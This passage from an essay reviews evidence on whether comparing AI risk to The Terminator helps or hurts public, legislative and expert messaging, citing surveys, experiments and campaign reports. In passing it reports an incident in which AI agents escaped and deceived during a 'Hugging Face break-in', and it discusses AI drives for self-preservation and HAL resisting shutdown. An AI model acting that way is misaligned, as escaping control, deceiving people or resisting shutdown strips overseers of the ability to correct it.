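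The two groups read different texts as well as seeing different pictures, so the gap of about half a point doesn't isolate the effect of Skynet. It is fairer to compare people who read the same warning. Everyone who read it averaged 2.41, so those who saw other pictures or none must have averaged roughly 2.5. Those who saw the film images with the warning therefore averaged about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale. The group was small, so the true difference could be anything from slight to nearly half a point, and picking out the lowest of 16 groups tends to exaggerate it.

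The result is weak evidence against the idea that the film makes a warning laughable. If a picture of the Terminator had made the warning seem sillier, people should have discounted it, and their support for AI should have stayed closer to that of people who read no warning. Instead, it fell further. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who don't know much about AI need a text with the same message to understand what a picture is meant to imply. This would also explain why the same pictures had no clear effect by themselves. However, people answering an anonymous online survey have no reason to worry about looking foolish, while a legislator who hears "Terminator" at a committee meeting may worry about what colleagues will think.

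It is also unclear whether a speaker who worries about extinction should want a lower score. Someone who took the danger seriously might oppose faster development but favour public funding for AI safety research, and these answers would move the score in opposite directions. The survey did not measure how likely people thought extinction was. It also measured opinion immediately after a sentence and a glance at some pictures, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

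Watching a whole film might have more effect than seeing a still. In an experiment by Appel and colleagues, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea afterward of what such robots are than people who watched a different film. According to PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence*, three experiments found that popular dystopian stories increased support for radical and even violent political action. So fiction can affect political attitudes, but sitting through a story is very different from hearing someone compare AI risk to one.

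### People who already watch science fiction

In the same survey, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction thought that people should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it, according to *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views*, from the University of Delaware's news service, UDaily. This seems to contradict the idea that frightening films turn people against AI. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found the result fascinating because the films so often make AI the villain.

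The figure doesn't show that the films made anyone like AI, because nobody assigned people to watch science fiction. People who already like technology may choose films about it. Something else could also produce both the viewing and the enthusiasm. American surveys had found that men, younger people and graduates were more favourable to AI than others. If those groups also watch more science fiction, its fans will be more favourable to AI on average, even if the films have no effect on them.

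In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) compared people who were similar in age, sex, education, income, politics, religion and several other respects, including how closely they followed technology news. In this comparison, the link between watching science fiction and supporting AI became too small to distinguish from chance. They also questioned 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. How much science fiction someone watched did not predict whether their support had risen or fallen.

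There were some exceptions. Among people who followed technology news regularly, the predicted score was 2.89 for keen viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who never watched it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time, encouraged fans to think of the friendly machines in films and to regard the menacing ones as exaggerated. Conversation seemed to have the opposite effect. The predicted score was 2.65 for fans who never talked about technology with friends or family, and 1.77 for those who talked about it nearly every day. Perhaps the frightening films give people more to talk about. But these combined effects explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later attitudes, and the researchers warn against making too much of them.

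Before any of them saw a picture of Skynet, the survey's 1,936 respondents answered an open-ended question about the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 35 of them, less than 2%, mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. About 11% mentioned science fiction of any kind, while 554 people mentioned robots and 245 mentioned computers. About 13% mentioned dangers of AI, such as machines taking over, surveillance or lost jobs, and hardly any of them also mentioned a film.

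Yudkowsky's experience was very different. When he brought up advanced AI in conversation, the first thing he heard was a reference to science fiction more than half the time. But advanced AI would bring such films to mind more readily than a neutral question about artificial intelligence does. Many people answered the survey with a single word, so it probably missed films that would have occurred to them a moment later. Even so, the survey weakens the claim that Americans get their fears of AI from Hollywood. People who mentioned science fiction were no more hostile to AI than similar people who didn't, whereas those who mentioned a danger were more hostile.

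### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of the comparison often also fear that people who are thinking about Skynet will stop thinking about biased software, fraud and lost jobs. The same concern applies to any talk of extinction. Zador and LeCun made this complaint about Skynet by name, and some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing problems.

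Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

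The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause present harms, but this effect was weaker in the third.

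One result points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four should appear to succeed by luck. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. On balance the evidence is against distraction, at least among people who have just read some headlines.

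Hoes announced the paper by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, objected strongly to that phrase but accepted the finding. The headlines resembled news and did not prompt readers to think of a film, so the experiment cannot show whether mentioning Skynet would have strengthened or weakened the warning. It also tested only individual readers. Government departments have limited budgets and ministers have limited time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that distraction could still occur in government even if the public can worry about two things at once.

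### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No experiment from 2025–2026 or earlier appears to have randomly assigned people to be told either that the danger from AI is like *The Terminator* or that it is not. Recent message tests, such as those by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), instead compare messages about extinction with messages about harms closer to people's own lives.

Such a test would be fairly cheap. Everyone could read the same short description of misalignment, but one group would first read an expert answering "yes, like Skynet, but without the androids", another would first read "no, it isn't like *The Terminator*", and a third would read neither answer. If the effect were about as large as the difference between Bingaman and colleagues' hopeful and warning texts, each group would need about 540 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. A team that can recruit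 4,800 people for one experiment, as Hoes and Gilardi did, could easily recruit that many.

The questions asked would matter more than the number of people. None of the existing experiments asked whether the person giving the warning seemed credible or ridiculous, which was what worried Piper and Mauricio. None measured attention either, because survey companies pay participants to read whatever appears on the screen. skluug's claim is about people who would otherwise have stopped listening, so a test would have to let participants leave. Researchers could, for instance, record who clicked on a link to read more and ask a month later what people remembered. Hoes and Gilardi's earlier studies did include a petition among their outcomes, but their paper concentrates on what people believed.

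The participants would also have to include some of the people speakers most want to reach. A national sample would contain too few of Englander's engineers or Mauricio's policy staff to analyse separately. Young and Carpenter's result for science fiction fans suggests that a film may influence a minority even if it has no effect on the average person.

### Nuclear war and the climate

Films about other dangers offer evidence on a larger scale, though without random assignment. In November 1983, around 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a drama on the American network ABC about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed people by telephone just before and after the broadcast. They found almost no change in opinions about nuclear weapons and defence policy, although commentators had expected a large shift. Most viewers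 already knew that nuclear war would be horrible, and the film did not show whether building more missiles or fewer would prevent it.

The Day After may have had more effect on President Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of nuclear missiles, and admirers of the film sometimes give it part of the credit. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and his first conclusion in the diary was that America needed a strong deterrent. New American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

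*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days, seems to have changed its viewers' beliefs. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that filmgoers were more worried about climate change than other people and more willing to act on it, even after allowing for differences in politics and background. But only about a tenth of American adults had gone to see it, and national opinion hardly changed.

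In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned people before and after they watched the same film. Viewers became more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. They had trouble separating the science from the drama, and many did not know what they could do about climate change. These results roughly fit the predictions of both sides of the Terminator argument, because the film made people care more, as skluug would expect, and made the most dramatic consequences seem less believable, as Piper fears. However, these viewers had just watched two hours of implausible weather, so their reactions may differ from those of people who only hear a film mentioned in conversation.

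### Did two films help to find the asteroids?

Fiction may have helped win support for the search for dangerous asteroids, a once-neglected risk. In the 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that astronomers had gone to Congress, won bipartisan support and largely completed their search. He credited this partly to luck. A comet had hit Jupiter and left an Earth-sized mark, and then *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which he thought were the first asteroid films, "made quite a splash in the public consciousness".

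They were not the first, since *Meteor*, with Sean Connery, had come out in 1979. The dates also leave the two films with less to do than Ord's account suggests:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Congress asks NASA to study the threat |
| January 1992 | NASA's scientists propose a network of telescopes, the Spaceguard Survey |
| July 1994 | Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hits Jupiter; in the same week, Congress asks for a plan to complete a search within ten years |
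| June 1995 | A NASA committee sets out how to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide |
| March 1998 | Newspapers report, wrongly, that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 |
| 8 May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| 21 May 1998 | NASA tells Congress that it is committed to reaching the 90% goal in ten years |
| 1 July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens |

*Armageddon* came out too late to influence NASA's commitment, unless its advance publicity did. *Deep Impact* opened 13 days before the commitment, when the goal was already nearly three years old. David Morrison, the NASA scientist who had led the 1992 study, recalls in *NEO News* (Morrison, 2000) that NASA in effect rejected the committee's recommendations in 1995 and changed its position in early 1998, at about the time of the false alarm and several television documentaries. His history of the decision does not mention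 either feature film. *NASA's NEAR-EARTH OBJECT (NEO) OBSERVATIONS PROGRAM*, the agency's own short history, says that the comet gave the work "significant impetus".

Popular Science's *What Hollywood gets wrong—and surprisingly right—about saving the world* argues that the films brought the threat to global attention and arguably helped to persuade some members of Congress to require the search. That is possible, because a commitment still has to be funded. The goal had no funding when the astronomer Clark Chapman testified at the hearing on 21 May, and a popular film may make it easier to keep paying for telescopes. No one has separated the films' effect from that of the real comet that astronomers had watched through their telescopes.

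In his testimony, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) used the comet in *Deep Impact*, a film everyone in the room had heard of, to explain how large an object would have to be to cause a mass extinction. He then told the committee not to worry about objects that large, because the chance of such an impact in the next century was about one in a million and, despite what happens in the film, people could do little to stop it. He thought the money should go toward the danger from objects about a mile wide. An impact by one of these might kill billions and had perhaps a one in a few thousand chance of happening within a century. Astronomers had found only about 245 of an estimated 2,000 asteroids big enough to worry about.

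The project had already taken its name, "Spaceguard", from *Rendezvous with Rama*, a novel by Arthur C. Clarke from the early 1970s, and nobody seems to have thought the survey less respectable for it. According to Morrison, astronomers had found 410 of the larger asteroids by the middle of 2000, out of a total they by then estimated at about 900. Ord later told 80,000 Hours that they had found about 95% of those between one and ten kilometres wide.

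Even so, the films may have made people aware of asteroids without convincing them that the danger is real. According to an interview in Scientific American, the public knows about impacts from *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* but doesn't really think of them as things that happen. The search did not depend on convincing the public, because it needed only a few committees and a small budget. The 1995 plan would have cost about $60 million over 15 years and called for the kind of telescopes that engineers already knew how to build.

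Ord was "not that optimistic" about repeating this success with other existential risks. His interviewer Robert Wiblin said that hardly anyone can deny what happens when a large rock hits the Earth, whereas how AI might cause a catastrophe is much easier to dispute. The other interviewer, Arden Koehler, noted that films already portray AI and engineered diseases as threats to humanity's existence. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so if a film were enough to produce a policy, it should have done so long before 2020. When the asteroid films came out, scientists had already agreed on a cheap remedy and Congress had already asked for it, whereas LeCun and Russell could not agree that AI needed a remedy.

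## Which audiences does the comparison draw in, and which does it put off?

In Young and Carpenter's study, reminding Americans of killer-robot films didn't change most people's views but seemed to harden those of devoted science fiction fans. An average can hide that kind of difference. Mauricio and skluug ended their argument agreeing that the Terminator comparison might attract some people and repel others, but they had no data on which people. There is now some data on voters, lawmakers and AI researchers, but most of it concerns warnings about extinction in general, and much of the advice about these audiences is still guesswork.

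### Conservative and liberal voters

In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down to show how they are reacting as they listen to a script, and then talk about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds that the American research company ran with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026.

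The script started with problems people already associated with AI, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then turned to catastrophe and finished with six regulations, including government safety tests and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In July, the case for taking catastrophe seriously rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the regulations whether or not a catastrophe worried them.

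For August, Engagious replaced the executives in its script with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face, and acknowledged that the risk sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Participants then brought up films and series themselves: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*.

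If any reminder of Hollywood made the danger ridiculous to these voters, a script that mentioned Hollywood should have done poorly, but this one did better than its predecessor. This mildly supports skluug and Yglesias, who wanted speakers to concede the resemblance and carry on. But Engagious changed the evidence and the framing at the same time, and also replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people "dumber", with a stronger one, that AI is "dehumanizing". The Hollywood line may have contributed nothing, or even lost some support that the break-in more than made up for. Separating the two effects would take four scripts, one for each combination of including or omitting the break-in and the Hollywood line, and far more people than fit in a few focus groups. Engagious credits the real example, and mentions the Hollywood line only as a possible reason why participants thought of films. Its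 summary contains no scores or group sizes.

Three or four weeks after the break-in, most of the participants did not know about it, which is another reason to doubt that its nickname, "Skynet Day", ever caught on.

The messengers may have been part of the trouble with the July script. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers to questions in March and April. One question quoted Musk's statement that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and asked whether they trusted him to manage that risk. The warning made sense to many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk, and several pointed out that he was building the thing he warned about. Someone can distrust Musk as a manager and still believe the warning, so this doesn't explain what happened in July. But it does make the comparison harder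 to judge, because Musk is its most famous user, and a voter who hears him predict a "Terminator outcome" is reacting to him as well as to the film.

Concrete examples don't always alarm people more than abstractions do. When Slingshot Strategies asked about AI in war, the most common response was opposition. When it then described how the American military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality approved. Military targeting is the real use of AI closest to Skynet's role, and hearing about a specific case seems to have made people more comfortable with it. The Hugging Face story presumably worked because the agents escaped and deceived, not just because it was specific.

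A larger test was more discouraging for anyone who wants to talk about extinction. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, which stopped people from rating everything highly. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

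In a forced ranking, one of the six themes has to come last even if all six are persuasive, so the result shows what people prefer but not that messages about extinction put anyone off. Engagious' participants heard about jobs, children and catastrophe in a single script and never had to choose between them, which may be why the two tests seem to disagree. They also heard about a real incident that happened nine months after the survey. Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes and styles of message, so their result is about extinction as a subject, whether or not a message mentions a film.

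They do argue, though, that *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* have given people familiar reference points for imagining a loss of control. But the heroes and killer robots, they write, leave audiences feeling that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains" and not in a sober policy debate. They connect this with the self-reference effect, the tendency to engage more readily with information that relates to one's own life. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so most people can relate it only to films. They infer this from research on other subjects, and acknowledge that they have no experiment showing the effect with messages about AI.

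They also count *The Day After* among films that mobilised the public. They say it succeeded because Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still within living memory in 1983, and that AI has no equivalent. But the telephone surveys found that opinion had moved little after the broadcast, so the film may have had less effect than they suppose.

Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the Seismic Foundation, argue that campaigners should begin with jobs and children, build public demand for regulation, and then make sure that the resulting rules, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, are broad enough to guard against catastrophe too. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they have no motive to play it down, but a poor score for extinction messages helps their case. They acknowledge a weakness in their strategy, which is that people in focus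 groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

### Believing it and caring about it

A voter can accept that AI may wipe out humanity and still put it well below the price of food. In The Argument's poll, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Subtracting that from the poll's totals gives the remaining figures:

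| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who expect extinction (2 out of 27) treat AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). The gap is small, though rounding makes its exact size uncertain. Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter prioritizes it, and most voters who do are worried about something else.

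This is a problem for skluug's hope that a famous film would convey how much the problem matters. If the comparison only makes people believe in the danger, it moves them from the second row of the table to the first but leaves them in the same column. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Lakshya Jain for The Argument, worried that only a crisis would change AI's salience. Jain compared this to *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls showed that overturning it would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the court did it.

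The poll took place several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot show whether the break-in changed anyone's priorities. Engagious' participants were shaken when they heard the story, but they were in a session where they were paid to think about AI.

How much people have already heard about AI risk may matter more than their politics. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a questionnaire both before and after the event. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, and nobody lowered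 it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised it and one lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised it, and two lowered it.

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was already around 50% before the talk. Some may have felt that they ought to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Still, the pattern fits skluug's guess that blunt talk about extinction has the most effect on newcomers, and it suggests that such talk has little effect on people who already know the arguments.

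### Members of Parliament and Congress

The fullest record of how lawmakers react comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with the British Parliament, has written two reports on its briefings. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers meetings with members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures up to May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) brings the count to 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 with the politicians themselves and 14 with only their staff.

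Neither account mentions *The Terminator* or science fiction. Both give detailed practical advice, such as wearing a suit and carrying a toothbrush, and the first also describes the objections that came up. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for writing chicken recipes, and that it wrote them badly. A parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. Others suspected chief executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. If jokes about Skynet had regularly derailed these meetings, they would probably appear among the objections.

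But lawmakers may have thought of the film without saying so. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to call a visitor's idea stupid, and according to the later account, some may at first find the subject "outlandish". Washington seems similar. Commenting on an account of meetings with congressional staff, a reader with experience there said that many staffers get their jobs because they are good at pretending to listen.

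García Martínez therefore pays attention to what lawmakers do. ControlAI asked them to sign a statement that begins by quoting experts on "the risk of extinction from AI". MPs and staffers who saw a draft had all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". In the first 70 or so meetings, one lawmaker in three agreed to support it, and by February 2026 more than 100 had done so.

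Embarrassment did play a part at first. According to García Martínez, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because taking a stance seemed riskier when nobody else had. Support then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 people had joined, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the campaign spread with much less effort. We would expect Price's reputation trap to weaken in this way. As more people signed, signing became less likely to make anyone look strange, even though the statement was as strange as before.

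The experts named in the statement probably helped as well. García Martínez found that "AI poses an extinction risk" invited the reply "How so?", but parliamentarians stopped to read the names when they saw a list of Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who had said much the same thing. Some remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." The list also includes Altman and Amodei, whose warnings had failed with the conservatives in Engagious' July groups. Politicians may give more weight to credentials than voters do, or the scientists on the list may have made the difference because they have less to gain from talking up AI.

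ControlAI had no comparison group, and lawmakers who accept a 45-minute briefing are presumably more curious than those who ignore the email. Constituents were also writing to their MPs through ControlAI's website, and some supporters got involved without meeting its staff, so 100 signatures from 140 briefings is not a success rate. Even so, a statement about AI causing extinction sounds very much like a film about the end of humanity, and the campaign is evidence that this resemblance doesn't necessarily put lawmakers off.

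García Martínez also says that some people wrongly assume an AI system would have to be "conscious or evil" to scheme against its developers. García Martínez does not blame Hollywood for this, but a speaker who mentioned Skynet without its motive could easily reinforce the mistake. But García Martínez also likes to joke that one robot doing a backflip gives people more of a gut feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch. If that is right, the androids that Yglesias wanted to leave out may be the part of the film that works best on politicians.

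Parliamentarians also want a message they can repeat, because they have to explain their position to constituents and colleagues. García Martínez finds them reluctant to speak about anything they cannot easily recall. *The Terminator* is easy to recall, but a politician who mentioned it in a debate would invite the sort of joke Obernolte makes about laser eyes. It is unclear from a private briefing how many would take that risk.

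García Martínez's meetings with lawmakers from different parties felt less different than expected. It mattered more whether a lawmaker had studied computer science, had worked on problems that need international coordination, such as the environment, or had a child in the technology industry. Engagious did find a difference between conservatives and liberals in July, but it was among American voters and concerned whether to believe certain executives.

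The American evidence on lawmakers is thinner. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a writer using the name Akash describes 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023. Akash typically played down loss of control and superintelligence, without hiding them, by listing them among other threats. The account is therefore better evidence of what a speaker expected to sound too speculative than of how staffers would have reacted. Akash later came to think that these dangers deserved more emphasis and that people in Washington had become more willing to hear about them.

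### Engineers and policy staff

Mauricio's intuition was that the film was most likely to put off engineers and policy staff. In *followup on terminator*, skluug quotes Mauricio's reasoning that these jobs select for people with "grounded/pragmatic interests", so a speaker should lean heavily towards "no, not like Terminator". Another reader, Gavin, was more definite, and wrote that the film's silliness had been "a serious obstacle" with the "proudly pragmatic majority" in academia and policy. But for most of the engineers Englander describes, thinking of the film did not make the danger seem less plausible. Mauricio, Gavin and Englander were all generalising from people they had met.

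A University College London survey gives Mauricio some support. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. One researcher who feared what people would do with AI added that this did not mean a "SkyNet-like scenario". Another complained that the public sees AI as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

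These two people use the film to name a fear they don't share. But they are only two out of several thousand, and Karanam quotes them as examples of other concerns. The question also asked for each person's greatest worry, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation, which is already happening. A further 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk.

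In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers, and rated a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest. They cared less for two philosophical accounts that are popular among people who already worry about extinction. Their complaints included too much emphasis on existential risk and fear, and too much speculation. Researchers who find a careful philosophical report too speculative seem unlikely to be persuaded by a comparison with The Terminator.

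But the 28 were rating how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each piece. Readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because they contained little to dispute. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish the posts and carry on as before. Another suspected that status explained much of the result, because the same sentence can seem deep from a respected colleague and "speculative" from a stranger. That reader suggested swapping the authors' names to test this, but Gates and Burns didn't have the money or enough access to researchers.

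Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Germany, reached similar conclusions by talking to people. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, from brief chats at a poster to invited talks. When Hobbhahn opened with extinction, academics were less likely to take the subject seriously, and some suspected the aim was to get attention. They became curious when the conversation opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what goes on inside a neural network.

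Academics who at first found the idea "unintuitive or sci-fi" usually gave Hobbhahn a chance to explain it, which counts against Mauricio's fear that busy people would dismiss a silly-sounding idea before they heard the arguments. But these academics were standing in front of a poster with its author beside them, and it is easier to close a web page than to walk away from someone. Like the forum user who had discussed this with Englander, Hobbhahn also found that researchers who agreed the problem was serious rarely did anything different afterwards.

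Only one of these studies assigned texts at random. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four passages. Two of the passages were a sober summary of the danger by Stuart Russell and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The other two were an older essay about several dangerous technologies and, as a control, a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction.

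Field found no significant difference between the groups of experts who read different passages, and nobody's views changed much. Aschenbrenner's vivid passage didn't make readers measurably more sceptical or more worried than Russell's did. Participants rated Russell's passage the most convincing, which may mean they prefer sober writing. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the study could have detected only a large effect.

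Field's survey is more useful for showing what this audience already thinks. Asked for the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Yet many of these experts accept a good part of the film's premise. Just over half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly Skynet's motive in *Terminator 2*, and only 35% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. Although 43% considered catastrophic risks overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

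Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never come across instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, so they may not know the theory behind the danger. Field suggests that "cartoonish" versions of it, such as *The Terminator*, get more public discussion than the technical work. This could help explain why the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried, but the correlations are modest, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

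These studies suggest that many engineers probably dislike alarm and speculation, and that some probably use the film as shorthand for both. But none of the studies had a speaker mention the film, so they don't show that mentioning it puts engineers off. Most of the evidence from conversations also dates from 2022, when Hobbhahn was already finding AI risk much easier to raise than three years earlier, partly because AI had improved enough for people to picture the danger.

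The most telling evidence about policy staff is a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Staffers and MPs who knew Parliament well told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement about extinction. Like Mauricio, they were judging what sensible colleagues would find too embarrassing. They were talking about the word "extinction", while Mauricio was talking about a film, which is harder to take seriously. But their mistake shows that people who work in a field can overestimate how easily their colleagues are put off.

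### Age and country

Younger people may be slightly more open to hearing about extinction. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, extinction ranked fourth of six themes among Americans aged 18 to 24, its best ranking, while people over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Hobbhahn found bachelor's and master's students the most receptive and professors the most dismissive, but spoke to only a handful of professors. Hobbhahn suggested that professors have careers invested in their current research and have seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing, explanations that concern seniority more than age.

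Harvard undergraduates don't fit the pattern. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. The surveys were a year apart, and Harvard undergraduates are an unusual group of young people.

Comparing countries is even harder, because the researchers asked different questions in different countries. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025, and found that the public ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. But they tested their messages only on Americans, and they warn that attitudes could be quite different outside rich democracies.

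The five-country survey identified one group that might respond to Skynet in particular. The "World Guardians", as the survey labels them, are fairly affluent, slightly older and socially progressive people who vote, sign petitions and worry more about the wider world than about their own jobs. Among them, 57% were concerned about AI making decisions in warfare. It is reasonable to guess that the military half of the *Terminator* story would mean more to them than to people worried about losing their jobs, but the survey did not ask them about it.

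## What can a speaker say instead?

A speaker who says AI risk isn't like *The Terminator* has to say what it is like. People have tried a cigarette company, another film, a Greek myth, a paperclip factory, a virus and the fate of the gorillas. The questions critics ask about Skynet apply to these too. Is the comparison familiar to the listener? Does it give the right reason why an AI might do harm, and a realistic idea of how? Does it convey that everyone could die? What would someone who took it literally want to do about the danger?

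### Six other comparisons

On *The Weeds*, after rejecting the film, Piper suggested the cigarette maker Philip Morris as a better comparison. The episode's description, in Vox's *An A.I. wrote this title* (2021), puts the choice as "more like Skynet, or... like Philip Morris?" The obvious reading is that tobacco companies made money from a product that killed people and denied the evidence for decades, and that AI companies might do the same. The comparison points to sensible remedies, such as independent testing and liability, and would suit listeners who worry mainly about what people do with AI. But a cigarette has no goals and doesn't resist a recall. It mostly kills the people who smoke it, and they can lower the risk by quitting. Someone who took the comparison at face value would expect a scandal, perhaps a very deadly one, but not the end of humanity. skluug wondered what an AI like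 Philip Morris would look like, and whether it would be a big deal.

HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a closer match. As skluug points out, HAL turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. This makes HAL a clearer case of instrumental convergence than Skynet, since the film gives HAL a goal besides staying switched on. HAL also has no android body to distract anyone. It hides its intentions, then kills with the ship's equipment. But it threatens only five people on one spacecraft, and the survivor switches it off, which is roughly what Neil deGrasse Tyson said he would do. Fortson reports a further objection from Russell, that nobody is going to wake up one day and find HAL running the world, because the advances will come gradually.

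Russell prefers the story of King Midas, which shows how a machine could do terrible harm by giving people exactly what they asked for. In one of his modern versions, someone asks an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a fast chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. The myth itself is less alarming, because Midas ruins one household and, in Ovid's telling, the god who granted the wish takes it back. With AI, Russell told Fortson, there may be no second chances. The myth also suggests that Midas should have worded his wish more carefully. Russell thinks that nobody can state everything they want, so he would build machines that start out unsure what people want and learn by asking questions and watching them.

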